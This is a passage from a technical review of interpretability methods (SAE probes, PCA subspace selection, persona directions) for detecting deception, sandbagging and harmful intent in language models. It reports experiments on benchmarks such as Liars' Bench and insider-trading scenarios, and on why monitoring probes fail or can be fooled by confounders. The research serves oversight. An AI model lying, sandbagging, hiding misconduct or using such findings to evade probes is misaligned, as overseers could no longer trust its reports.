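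The comparison slightly favours the ordinary probe, because the researchers already knew that punctuation was the confounder when they looked at its list of top tokens. The probe also gives one combined score, so a strong confounder could hide a weaker one in that list, whereas an SAE can show several at once, each with its own examples. But the automatic descriptions of SAE latents can be misleading. The best latent for recognising places in Italy had an AUROC of 0.989 but was described as "names of researchers and scientific authors", so anyone pruning by description would probably have removed it.

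In one result, having fewer inputs did seem to protect a probe from bad labels. In a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, the best latent often contradicted labels that were wrong. Three language models classified 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote differed from 25% of the labels. Logistic regression on the activations also exposed many of the errors. But on the mislabelled sentences, the single latent matched the corrected labels most often, followed by a probe with 128 latents, which did considerably better than logistic regression.

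All three had similar accuracy over the whole corrected test set, so the single latent must have done worse on sentences whose original labels were correct. It was less able to learn the labellers' mistakes, but also less able to learn grammar. The labels in instruction pairs are also systematically wrong whenever the model disobeys the instruction, so the same trade-off could arise there.

### Detecting harmful intent

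Smith and colleagues at DeepMind tested SAE probes on one safety task, detecting whether a user's request has a harmful purpose. They used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, again at layer 20. The training data combined harmful requests from one collection with harmless ones from another. It also included jailbreaks, which are texts designed to get a model to comply with a harmful request, and harmless tasks involving harmful-looking text, such as counting its words. The shifted test set had 3,850 examples, with requests from other sources and different jailbreaks and harmless tasks.

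A dense linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the shifted data. No single latent could fit even the training set. SAE probes with around 20 latents fit the training set and did nearly perfectly on similar test data, but they did distinctly worse on the shifted data. The team had expected the opposite. The SAEs were originally trained on general text, and further training on chat closed only about half of the gap to the dense probe.

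One of their experiments separates the effect of the SAE's errors from the effect of using few latents. They trained a linear probe on the SAE's full reconstruction of each activation, so the probe lacked only what the SAE had failed to reproduce. The table shows how much lower this probe's AUROC was than that of a probe trained on the original activations.

| SAE | Training data | Similar test data | Shifted data |
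|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Further trained on chat | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The loss is negligible on familiar data, at about 0.002, and about 20 times larger on shifted data. The error term evidently contained information that the probe needed mainly when the requests changed. A developer who checked an SAE only on data like the training set might wrongly conclude that nothing important was missing. Anyone who applies SHIFT and discards the error term could make the same mistake.

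However, the researchers made this comparison after using SAE latents to clean the data. In an early version of the data, one of the latents that best separated the classes responded to question marks. The harmless collection contained questions, while every harmful request was an instruction. The researchers removed this difference and several others in formatting before training the final probes. A dense probe trained on the original data would presumably have learned these cues and generalised less well. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this works against SAEs in their comparison, though they think simpler methods might also have found the cues with more time.

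The near-perfect dense probe was trained on data from which the known confounders had been removed, so its performance does not show that a dense probe would have avoided them. The experiment would be more informative for deception if it also included both kinds of probe trained on the uncleaned data, and an SAE probe with the question-mark latent removed.

The team concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability and moved its research away from them for the time being. It still recommends SAEs for exploring unexplained behaviour and debugging datasets.

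### Objections to the harmful-intent test

One commenter on the post argued that the test was unfair to SAEs. Training a linear probe on clean labelled data is close to the ideal way to find a concept that a person has already defined, and the latents cannot contain more information than the activations they come from. The model's own concept, which the commenter calls "schmarmful intent", might differ slightly from the human one, with an imagined correlation of 0.98 between the two. An SAE that correctly found the model's concept would then score worse than a probe trained on the human labels. A better test might be to predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request.

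This is a reasonable objection to judging SAEs in general by the result, but it does not make SAE probes better at detecting harmful requests, because the developer's definition is the one that matters for that purpose. Deception is less clear-cut, because whether a reply is deceptive depends partly on what the model represents as true and what it is trying to achieve. If the labels record only which instruction the model received, the model's own concept of deceiving someone could be a better target. The SAE would then need a latent for that concept, and someone would have to recognise it.

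In the same discussion, Marks estimated that only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability comes from discovering problems nobody anticipated. He thinks more of it comes from overseeing a model's reasoning when no available data isolate the part of interest, as in SHIFT's original setting. The harmful-intent data do not have this limitation. The researchers could write harmless requests that look harmful, and harmful ones that look harmless, so they had the examples needed to train a supervised probe.

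Someone replied that they did not expect such situations to arise much if developers were willing to put as much effort into creating data as into interpretability. This seems right for simple factual lies but less convincing for sandbagging, because researchers have found it hard to produce clear examples of it.

### Dense and SAE probes on deception

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had already found that SAE probes separated deceptive replies from ordinary chat less well than logistic regression on activations did. *Beyond Liars' Bench* compares the two kinds of input across several probe designs. The probes read layer 31 of Gemma-2-27B, either directly or through a Gemma Scope SAE with 131,072 latents, and learned from 1,000 DolusChat examples. There were four test sets:

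- **Convincing game.** The model tries to persuade the user of something false about itself, for instance that it is human.
- **Gender secret.** The model denies knowing the user's gender.
- **Harm-pressure choice.** The model picks a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question in a harmful context.
- **Harm-pressure knowledge.** The model denies knowing how to do something hazardous.

Each cell in the table gives the AUROC on activations, then the AUROC on SAE latents. The quadratic probe adds products of pairs of inputs to a linear probe. Truth2D uses only two directions, one for truth and one for whether a statement contains a negation.

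| Test set | Logistic regression | Quadratic | Truth2D | Difference of means | INLP | Trained on the same test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 0.67, 0.67 | 0.69, 0.66 | 0.66, 0.65 | 0.53, 0.63 | 0.67, 0.68 | 0.92, 0.92 |
| Gender secret | 0.51, 0.46 | 0.48, 0.43 | 0.46, 0.44 | 0.44, 0.45 | 0.50, 0.45 | 0.77, 0.78 |
| Harm-pressure choice | 0.48, 0.48 | 0.51, 0.52 | 0.48, 0.47 | 0.48, 0.49 | 0.48, 0.47 | 0.61, 0.61 |
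| Harm-pressure knowledge | 0.35, 0.31 | 0.54, 0.48 | 0.38, 0.34 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.36, 0.30 | 0.79, 0.76 |

Outside the last column, probes trained on the latents do worse in 13 of the 20 comparisons, better in five and equally well in two. Most differences are small. The largest is a gain of 0.10 for the difference-of-means probe on the convincing game, where that probe had been well behind the others.

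The paper names harm pressure as the main exception, where SAE latents improved some scores and seemed to help separate deception from safety-related signals. The AUROCs hardly support this. The latents raise AUROC by at most 0.01 on the multiple-choice questions and lower it for every probe on the denials of knowledge.

Recall (the share of lies flagged at a fixed threshold) rose in a few cases. For example, the quadratic probe flagged 20% of the false denials when trained on activations and 36% when trained on SAE latents. But its AUROC fell from 0.54 to 0.48, so it was no better at ranking lies above honest replies, and it probably flagged more honest replies as well.

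The last column comes from probes trained on half of each test set and tested on the other half. They use the model's activations after a follow-up question about whether it had been deceptive. In this column, probes on the latents perform almost exactly as well as probes on the activations, so the SAE kept most of the signal that a probe could use given the right training data.

This experiment is a weak test of the original hypothesis for two reasons. The researchers describe no step that narrows the 131,072 latents down to a few, so the SAE probe may have had many more weights than the dense one. Most of the dense probes also performed near or below chance, so any spurious feature the SAE removed might have been only one of many.

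### Choosing latents by their descriptions

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) searched existing descriptions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's SAE latents for words related to deception and kept only the 1,598 latents that matched. They trained a logistic regression on the maximum, minimum and average of each latent over the reply, a total of 4,794 inputs. The selection did not depend on the labels, so a latent for writing style or reply length could be included only if its description matched the search.

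On DolusChat replies similar to the training data, this SAE detector had an AUROC of 0.903, while a dense detector, logistic regression on the last token's activations, had 0.993. The SAE detector scored the truthful reply as more deceptive in 9.7% of pairs of one truthful and one deceptive reply, about 14 times as often as the dense detector. The dense detector was still much better when both had only 300 training examples, although Cundy and Gleave had thought that preselected latents might be more useful with few labels.

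The word list was broad, including "evidence", "loyal", "twist" and "oath" as well as "deceit" and "mislead". If the search matched substrings, "lying" would also have matched "applying" and "underlying". Many of the 1,598 latents may therefore have had little to do with deception. A careful judge could have made a better selection, but it would probably have been smaller and might have lost even more of the signal.

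The drop from 0.993 to 0.903 could mean that the selection discarded real information about deception, spurious features, or both. Cundy and Gleave found by hand that their dense detector depended mostly on whether the reply was truthful but also somewhat on its syntax, and that they could construct a reply to fool it. Some of the dense detector's advantage on familiar data may come from such cues. The DolusChat scores alone can't show whether it does, so both detectors would have to be run on data where the cues no longer predict the label, such as the persona replies with a shared prompt. If the SAE detector's score fell less there, it might be worth using despite its lower score on DolusChat.

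### A favourable result with max-pooling

The best results for SAE probes come from combining latents over all the tokens of a text. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, used an SAE with 512,000 latents on activations from OpenAI's GPT-4o. They represented each latent by its highest value anywhere in the text,

mᵢ = max fᵢ(xₜ), taken over all tokens t

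and trained a logistic regression on the 1,000 latents with the largest average difference between the classes. This is called max-pooling. The tasks were to detect harassment, violence, incorrect answers to factual questions and the sentiment of film reviews. None was deception, although a monitor for incorrect answers is fairly close to a truth probe.

With enough training data, max-pooled SAE probes did better than dense probes on the last token. They did worse on sentiment when there were few examples, possibly because the last token already contained most of the information about sentiment. On harassment, probes trained on the largest training set were competitive with only ten latents. Max-pooling the activations themselves did not bring the improvement that max-pooling the latents did. The highest value of a single activation coordinate over a text is not very informative, but if a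 latent represents insults, its highest value shows whether the text contains one.

The advantage may owe more to reading every token than to the SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues tested max-pooled SAE probes on 60 datasets, where they beat a dense last-token probe 19.6% of the time. SAE probes on the last token alone had won only 2.2% of the time. The researchers then added a dense probe that can also read the whole text:

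score = Σ aₜ (v·xₜ), where aₜ = exp(q·xₜ) / Σᵤ exp(q·xᵤ)

Here v is an ordinary probe direction, and q is a second learned vector that determines the weight aₜ of each token. With this probe among the options, the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%. Tillman and Mossing did not test this probe. They found that a dense last-token probe did about as well as SAE probes, and needed less data, if they first asked the model whether the text contained what the probe was meant to detect. Asking this requires extra computation for every text, which max-pooling avoids.

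The results are less favourable on shifted data, which matters more for removing spurious features. Tillman and Mossing trained probes for harassment and violence on English text and tested them on other languages. They also tested how well the probes generalised across chat and non-chat formats. In two of these four cases, SAE probes generalised worse than dense last-token probes that performed equally well on familiar data. The weakness was clearest when the language changed, which fits the example of the living-room latent that did not activate on French text.

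Max-pooling could also introduce a confounder. If an irrelevant latent has a 1% chance of being active at each token, it will be active at least once in 33% of 40-token replies and 87% of 200-token replies. If the lies in the training data are longer than the honest replies, a probe could use many such latents to measure length. Averaging over tokens weakens this effect, but it also dilutes a real signal that appears at only one or two tokens. Cundy and Gleave gave their SAE detector both the maximum and the average, and it still performed much worse than the dense detector.

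## Selecting principal components that transfer

SHIFT and SAE probes both need a dictionary trained on a large amount of text. A developer can get a set of directions with less compute by applying principal component analysis (PCA) to the probe's own training activations, and then train the probe on only some of those directions. Daniel Yoo and Adrians Skapars tested this on deception in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* ("OOD" means out-of-distribution).

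### Principal component analysis

PCA finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most, without using labels. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the first principal component is the unit vector u that maximises uᵀΣu, the variance of u·x over activations x. Each later component maximises the same quantity among unit vectors perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

Replacing the activations with their scores on all the components only rotates the coordinates. Logistic regression with the usual penalty on squared weights then makes the same predictions as before, so any benefit has to come from leaving components out.

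In the two-coordinate example, where the activation is (y, 2s) and E[ys] = 0.9, the scores on the two components are

first component: 0.42y + 1.81s (97% of the variance)

second component: 0.91y − 0.85s (3% of the variance)

The table gives the AUROC of a probe that uses only one of them.

| Relation of s to y in the test data | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| s = y in 95% of examples (source data) | 0.9975 | 1 |
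| s independent of y | 0.75 | 1 |
| s = −y throughout | 0 | 1 |

The first component fails the same way as the difference-of-means probe. The second always ranks deceptive replies above honest ones, although it accounts for very little of the variance. But when s equals y, its scores are only 0.06 and −0.06. With noise of standard deviation 0.5 in both coordinates, it would classify 57% of the source data correctly, so a developer with no other data would probably discard it.

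### What a probe trained on role-play misses

Yoo and Skapars trained their probes on the role-play scenarios from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. GPT-4o labelled the 371 replies, and removing the ambiguous ones left 59 honest and 172 deceptive. The three target sets also come from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. In Insider Trading Report, a trading bot can admit or hide that it used inside information. In Insider Trading Confirm, the bot has already hidden its use of inside information, and someone asks it to confirm that it used none. The third is the sandbagging set.

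They averaged activations over each reply at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, rescaled each coordinate using the source data, and kept the first 100 principal components. They chose layer 15 because it had the best cross-domain AUROC in earlier work by Ying and colleagues. All the probes were penalised logistic regressions.

The baseline probe used the full activations and only source labels. Other probes, trained for comparison on labelled target data, used the same 100 source components and five-fold cross-validation.

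| Target set | Honest / deceptive examples | AUROC, source-trained baseline | AUROC, target-trained on 100 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider Trading Report | 194 / 61 | 0.706 | 0.936 |
| Insider Trading Confirm | 38 / 84 | 0.874 | 0.950 |
| Sandbagging | 375 / 246 | 0.606 | 0.869 |

The 100 components therefore contain enough information to separate honest from deceptive replies in every target set. The source-trained probe does worse because it learns a direction that doesn't transfer well to those sets.

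### Searching with target labels

To find out whether a source-trained probe could do better on fewer components, Yoo and Skapars ran a greedy search:

1. Start with no components.
2. For each unused component, add it to the current set, train a probe on the source data using that set, and measure its AUROC on labelled target data.
3. Keep the component that raises the AUROC most.
4. Repeat until no component raises it by more than 0.001.

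They ran the search with five-fold cross-validation, selecting components on four fifths of the target data and testing the resulting probe on the remaining fifth. On average the search kept 15 components for Insider Trading Report, 8 for Insider Trading Confirm and 14 for Sandbagging. The AUROC rose to 0.929 on Insider Trading Report and 0.832 on Sandbagging, close to that of probes trained on the target data. The search is an oracle because it uses the target labels, and a developer who had those labels could train a probe on them directly.

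Three simpler rankings did not recover the same performance:

- **By variance.** The components with the most variance did as well as the greedy choice on Insider Trading Confirm but far worse on the other two sets.
- **By source-probe weight.** This ranking multiplies the absolute value of each component's weight by the component's standard deviation. The selected components transferred only about as well as the full activations.
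- **By target-probe weight.** The same calculation with a target-trained probe worked well on Insider Trading Report, was worse than greedy selection on Insider Trading Confirm, and gave an AUROC below 0.5 on Sandbagging.

The last failure occurs even though the ranking uses target labels, because those labels only determine which components the probe may use. The weights still come from the source data. Suppose a component is high for honest replies in role-play and high for deceptive replies in sandbagging. A target-trained probe gives it a large weight, so the ranking selects it, but the source-trained probe gives it a weight with the wrong sign for the target data. The greedy search avoids such components because it tests the source-trained weights directly.

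This also suggests a less interesting explanation for the oracle's success. If the source labels were random, about half of the components would still get a weight with the right sign for the target data, and the search could keep those. Suppose that the components are independent and normally distributed in the target data, and that the half with the right sign accounts for half of the squared distance between the classes. If a probe on all the components would have an AUROC of A, an ideally weighted probe on this half would have an AUROC of

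Φ(Φ⁻¹(A) / √2)

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 0.86 for Insider Trading Report and 0.79 for Sandbagging, not far below the oracle's 0.929 and 0.832. Random source weights would also have the wrong relative sizes, so a real search would probably do worse than this. Repeating the search with shuffled source labels would show how much of the oracle's performance depends on deception. Yoo and Skapars do not report this control, but they acknowledge that the existence of a transferable subspace is "perhaps unsurprising" in a fully linear method.

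The selected components also differ a lot between target sets. When the search ran on each full target set, it selected five components for more than one set. Random selections of the same sizes would share about four on average. The search therefore gives little evidence that a single group of components works for all three kinds of deception.

### Selecting components with a language model

Yoo and Skapars then tried to choose components without any target data. For each of the 100 components, they gave GPT-5-mini the eight highest-scoring and eight lowest-scoring role-play examples. The model described how the two groups differed and rated from 1 to 10 how useful the component would be for detecting deception in other settings. They told it to give low ratings to surface cues, such as habits of wording, and to reserve ratings of 5 or more for directions plausibly related to a general strategy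 of deception.

No component scored above 6. Because the ratings were noisy, they ran the judge twice and kept the 19 components that scored 6 both times. They then trained a probe on those 19, using only the role-play labels.

| Target set | Baseline | 19 components chosen by the judge | Greedy oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider Trading Report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

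On Insider Trading Report, the selection closes

(0.881 − 0.706) / (0.929 − 0.706) = 0.175 / 0.223 = 78%

of the gap between the baseline and the oracle. The same calculation for Sandbagging gives 0.056 / 0.226, or 25%. In other words, the share of honest-deceptive pairs that the probe ranks incorrectly falls from 29% to 12% on Insider Trading Report, but only from 39% to 34% on Sandbagging. Insider Trading Confirm is uninformative because the baseline was already high and most selection methods did about equally well.

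The improvement on Insider Trading Report is too large to be due to sampling error. With 61 deceptive and 194 honest replies, the standard errors of the two AUROCs are about 0.04 and 0.03. On Sandbagging, both standard errors are about 0.023, so the gain is about 1.7 times the standard error of the difference if the two AUROCs are treated as independent. The uncertainty in the difference is probably smaller because both probes scored the same replies, but these standard errors do not include the variation from using a different set of 59 honest training examples.

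Two controls support the judge's selection. A probe trained on the 19 components with the most variance did much worse on Insider Trading Report and Sandbagging, and one trained on the 81 components the judge rejected did worse on all three sets. A comparison with many random sets of 19 components would also be useful, because it would show how often a random selection does equally well.

The judge's result is in some ways more impressive than the oracle's, because the judge had no target labels and so could not have matched signs to them. The judge did know that the goal was to detect deception elsewhere, but a developer would know that too.

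### Deception or denial

The selected components may transfer well from role-play to insider trading because both datasets contain the same confounder, so good transfer does not show that they represent deception. Many of the judge's descriptions are about denial. Component 62 contrasts denying or deflecting with giving details, and component 57 contrasts innocent explanations with incriminating specifics. Component 86 is about hedging and defensive wording, and all three received a 6.

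In the insider-trading scenario, a deceptive reply usually denies using the tip and an honest one admits it. A probe that detected denial would therefore do well there, but it would also flag a trading bot that truthfully said it had received no tip. In sandbagging, the deceptive reply is a deliberately wrong answer rather than a denial, and the judge's selection helped much less. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because sandbagging also differs from role-play in other ways. A simple way to check would be to test the probe on truthful denials and false confessions.

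The ratings are sometimes hard to justify. The judge described components 4, 7 and 8 in almost the same way, as contrasts between denying and admitting, but gave component 4 a 6 and the other two a 3 and a 4. It rated components 7 and 8 lower because they relied on surface cues such as an explicit "No", although it also described component 4 as relying on explicit answers.

The judge also gave a 3 to component 9, which it described as distinguishing talk of illness and leave from talk of projects. The greedy search selected this component for both Insider Trading Report and Sandbagging. The judge may have missed something in it, or the search may have picked it by luck. Of the five components that the search selected for more than one target, three had the top rating. This would happen a little under 5% of the time if the judge had chosen its 19 components at random, so the two methods agree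 somewhat, but not much.

Yoo and Skapars acknowledge that their claims about what each component encodes are only descriptive. They did not ablate the high-scoring components while the model was running to see whether its behaviour changed. They also used only one model, one layer and one source dataset. No independent replication appears to have been published.

### Differences from SHIFT

Like SHIFT, this method relies on a judge who reads examples. But SHIFT removes only the latents that the judge rejects. Here the judge inspects all 100 components, whether or not the original probe uses them, and the new probe may use only those the judge approves. This is stricter because it also excludes anything the judge never considered.

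The main disadvantage is that the components come from the source data. If deception and the confounder always coincide in the two-coordinate example, PCA finds a single component that combines them, and no judge could separate the two by accepting or rejecting it. Component selection therefore needs some examples in which deception and the confounder differ, although it doesn't need labels for the confounder. SHIFT can still work without such examples if the SAE has separate latents for deception and the confounder.

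Single components may also be hard for a judge to interpret. PCA makes the components perpendicular and uncorrelated, but concepts in a model need not be either. If several components have nearly equal variance, changing a few training examples can rotate them into one another, which changes what each one appears to mean. With only 231 examples, this is a particular risk for the later components. Yoo and Skapars compared each component with the latents of an SAE and found that later components resembled the latents less, so they kept only the first 100. But the greedy search mostly chose components from the middle and end of that range, where descriptions are likely to be less reliable.

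The idea has a precedent in image classification, where *Spurious Features Everywhere* uses PCA components and their visualisations to find harmful spurious features in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. An image classifier's mistake may be easier to recognise than a deception probe's, because a person can look at the background that the classifier relies on.

### Components from deceptive and honest personas

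In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) avoid using a judge by computing the components from data designed to vary in honesty. Skapars worked on both studies, so this is more related work than an independent check.

The experiment used prompts for eight deceptive personas, such as a spin doctor and a plausible denier, seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower and a fact checker, and a default assistant. Llama 3.2-3B answered the same ten questions as each persona, under two versions of the instructions. Averaging the activations over all of a persona's answers gave one vector per persona. This removes much of what is specific to one question, so differences between the personas should account for most of the remaining variation.

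The first principal component of these vectors separated the deceptive personas from the honest ones, with the default assistant close to the honest group. Mahadik and Skapars then projected activations from five deception datasets onto the first three persona components and trained probes on the resulting three numbers.

Projection improved the AUROC for most pairs of different training and test datasets, and the largest gains came where ordinary probes had transferred worst. When the training and test data came from the same dataset, projection sometimes made the probe worse, as expected if the discarded directions contained cues specific to that dataset. The paper also compares the method with random subspaces and with components computed from the training dataset, and reports broadly similar patterns on an 8-billion-parameter model.

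The same method worked for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user. The sycophancy datasets fell into two groups, and ordinary probes transferred well within each group but poorly between them. Components computed from deceptive and sycophantic personas together often improved transfer between the two behaviours. This is useful for a general monitor, but it suggests that some of these components may be too broad to identify deception in particular.

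The persona prompts could introduce another confounder. Many of the questions ask what to disclose, for example whether to mention serious risks that a favourable summary leaves out. A deceptive persona might openly recommend leaving them out, which would be advising deception without deceiving the user. The first component could then partly represent approval of concealment. The study tried several families of personas before settling on these, and adding more did not always help, so it is uncertain how well a new set would work.

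### Small subspaces and additional datasets

A subspace does not transfer better just because it is small. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied the correctness of answers, rather than deception, in 11 language models. It used partial least squares, which resembles PCA but looks for directions that covary strongly with the labels. For a label with two values, the first direction is the difference between the class means, so in the two-coordinate example partial least squares would choose the same confounded direction as the difference-of-means probe.

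On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the best number of directions was between two and eight for every model. Using more made the probe worse. For GPT-2, the AUROC fell from 0.758 with three directions to 0.621 with 32.

Probes trained only on TruthfulQA had average AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other datasets. Cho and colleagues found that a small subspace worked well for each dataset, but the directions differed between datasets. Training on several datasets together raised the average AUROC on held-out datasets from 0.660 to 0.905 for Qwen2-7B and from 0.394 to 0.806 for Mistral-7B, but barely helped the smallest GPT-2 model. All the models under one billion parameters also lacked instruction tuning, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of size from that of instruction tuning.

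There is a theoretical reason to use several datasets. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) models the problem as finding a subspace in which the data and their relation to the label stay the same across environments. Identifying the whole subspace generally requires every spurious direction to change in some environment. A single source dataset provides no such variation, so a developer needs other information. Yoo and Skapars used the judge's knowledge of deception, and Mahadik and Skapars used the choice of personas.

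### Whether different lies share a subspace

No selection method can work if the source and target data share no useful directions. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that truth probes trained on different tasks have low similarity, and that probes trained to use few features have few of those features in common. Combining several probes did not make them generalise reliably either. The paper concludes that models have several irreconcilable representations of truth.

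Ying and colleagues think that low similarity between probes is weaker evidence than it appears. Ordinary cosine similarity counts every dimension equally, even those along which the activations hardly vary. They instead use

cos(w₁, w₂) = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. This equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on that data. In their experiments on Llama 3.3 70B, it explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. Calculating it for a new kind of lie requires a probe trained on that kind, so it can explain a failure but not predict one without labels.

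*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* seems to offer direct evidence against a deception subspace. It applies PCA to the differences in activations between deceptive and honest versions of each example, then compares the variance along each component with a null distribution made by randomly flipping the signs of the differences. In three kinds of deception data on the 4B and 27B Gemma 3 models, no component's variance exceeded the 95th percentile of the null distribution. The paper concludes that deception has no statistically significant linear subspace, and that probes work by combining many weak features.

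However, the negative result is only weak evidence against a deception subspace, because this test was very unlikely to find one. Flipping the sign of a difference vector d leaves ddᵀ unchanged, so the flipped data have the same average ddᵀ as the real data. PCA then subtracts the mean, which removes any consistent shift due to deception from the real data. In the flipped data, these shifts nearly cancel in the mean, so they remain in the variance. A consistent deception direction therefore tends to make the real variances smaller than the null ones. As expected, all eight reported ratios for the first component are at most 1.000.

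Even if a shared direction exists, the model may not use it to decide what to say. Ying and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B at layer 15, the same layer that Yoo and Skapars read. They added truth directions to the model's computation and measured the change in the log-probability of correct answers minus that of incorrect ones. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while a direction that worked across all kinds lowered it by 0.07. The effects are small and the questions tested only factual knowledge, but the results suggest that the components that transfer best in a monitor may not be the ones an ablation experiment would identify as causes of the model's behaviour.

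## Results on other kinds of lies and on lies models produce themselves

Probes usually do much worse on kinds of lies that are missing from their training data. Removing a confounder could help, but not if the old and new kinds of lies share no useful direction.

Another possible cause is that many training sets contain statements that researchers wrote or inserted, so a probe might learn features that are absent when the model lies in its own words.

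### Liars' Bench

Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues created Liars' Bench (2025) to test detectors on many kinds of lies. According to Al Zami and colleagues, it has 72,863 on-policy lies and honest replies from four models: Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B-Instruct and Gemma-3-27B-it. Liars' Bench uses much the same method as Ren and colleagues to establish what a model believes.

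| Dataset | Why the model lies | What it lies about |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed deception | the system prompt tells it to | whether a simple statement is true |
| Convincing game | the prompt tells it to convince the user | itself, such as whether it is human |
| Insider trading | it wants to hide misconduct | its use of a tip |
| Harm-pressure choice | the user has a harmful purpose | the answer to a multiple-choice question |
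| Harm-pressure knowledge | the user has a harmful purpose | whether it knows an answer |
| Gender secret | researchers fine-tuned it to | whether it knows the user's gender |
| Soft trigger | researchers fine-tuned it to, when a trigger phrase appears | the answers to yes-or-no questions |

The benchmark's main probe is trained on instruction pairs and reads layer 20 on Llama. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest replies passed, was close to chance on most datasets. A language model that judged the transcripts did best overall, but it could not detect false denials of knowledge, because the transcripts do not show what information the tested model has. Only a probe trained on the benchmark's own data detected these denials.

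A poor choice of layer explains part of this failure. When Al Zami and colleagues used the same recipe at the middle layer, the mean AUROC across datasets rose from 0.682 to 0.778 on Llama and from 0.527 to about 0.783 on Gemma. On Llama, the whole gain came from false denials of knowledge, where the AUROC rose from 0.12 to 0.936. The average on the other four datasets fell from about 0.82 to 0.74.

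*Beyond Liars' Bench* also finds that the best layer depends on the kind of lie. It compares logistic regression probes trained on DolusChat at two depths in Mistral. All figures are AUROCs, and the last column is again for a probe trained on half of each test set.

| Test set | 20% depth | 66% depth | Trained on the same test set, 66% depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
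| Gender secret | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harm-pressure choice | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Harm-pressure knowledge | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The deeper layer helps with the first two sets but makes harm-pressure choice much worse. False denials of knowledge remain inverted at both depths, whereas on Llama the middle layer corrected them. The two experiments used different models, training data and depths, so it is unclear which difference matters.

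The same paper varies the kind of lie in the training data. DolusChat contains fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and the best kind to train on depended on the test set and the layer. At 20% depth, for example, training on omissions worked best for detecting false denials of knowledge, and training on exaggerations worked best for the convincing game. A mixture of all three was never best. The training sets were small and the paper reports no significance tests, so the exact ranking is unreliable.

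### Training on one kind of lie

Al Zami and colleagues also trained one probe on each of Llama's five datasets and one on instruction pairs, then tested each probe on the other five sets. The probes averaged 0.983 on their own datasets and 0.732 on the others. Six of the 30 transfer scores were below 0.5.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, found a similar gap using small neural networks as probes. They trained the probes on instructed deception in all four models and tested them on up to three other kinds of lies. With the most data and the deepest access to the model, the AUROC averaged 0.99 on instructed deception and 0.67 on the other kinds.

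Several of their results point to spurious features:

- A probe that used only word counts from the question and reply reached 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma. The lies were therefore partly recognisable from their wording.
- On Llama, the loss was smallest on the convincing game (0.18), where the system prompt can also tell the model to lie. It was largest on harm-pressure choice (0.49), where nobody tells it to.
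- Beyond about 560 training transcripts, probes with access to activations kept improving on instructed deception but started to get worse on other lies. Probes that used only the text and the probabilities of the reply showed no comparable decline.

Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes partly learned to detect the instruction to lie. The probes did not use activations from the system prompt, but the activations over a reply can carry traces of it. However, extra data lowered transfer by only 0.015 to 0.028 on average, compared with a total gap of 0.32, and in two cases it improved transfer. This comparison would not reveal a confounder that a probe learns from its first hundred examples.

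Inversions also occur outside Liars' Bench. In an experiment on five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, probes trained on the role-play replies from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had AUROCs of 0.157 to 0.273 on their sandbagging data. The role-play replies are free-form and the sandbagging replies are multiple-choice answers, so the difference in format may explain the inversion. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote all the text, so none of it was on-policy for the smaller models.

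### False denials of knowledge

The harm-pressure knowledge dataset illustrates how misleading a single AUROC can be. On Llama, 125 of the 139 lies deny knowing the answer, compared with 135 of the 2,000 honest replies. A rule that flags every denial, without reading any activations, therefore has an AUROC of

½ + ½ (125/139 − 135/2000) = 0.916

Flagging every denial gives an AUROC of 0.916, and flagging every reply that is not a denial gives 0.084. So a probe that responds only to the words of a denial could score far above or far below chance, depending on its sign. The scores of 0.12 at layer 20 and 0.936 at the middle layer are both close to these values.

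*Beyond Liars' Bench* interprets its inverted scores as evidence that a fabrication's internal representation is the reverse of a false denial's. Wording is a simpler explanation, although the counts above are for Llama and the inverted scores are for Mistral.

To control for wording, Al Zami and colleagues selected the replies that consist of exactly "I do not know the answer." There were 78 lies and 112 honest denials. They compared several directions at the middle layer:

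- The instruction-pair probe uses the benchmark's recipe.
- The persona direction, from Mahadik and Skapars, is the difference in mean activations between deceptive and honest role-play.
- The knowledge direction comes from 60 questions that the model can answer and 60 that nobody can. Researchers inserted the same denials after every question and took the difference in mean activations, so the words of the reply can't affect it.

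| Direction | AUROC, whole dataset | AUROC, identical replies |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-pair probe | 0.936 | 0.779 |
| Persona direction | 0.593 | 0.715 |
| Knowledge direction | 0.865 | 0.793 |
| Random directions, 97.5th percentile | 0.926 | 0.733 |

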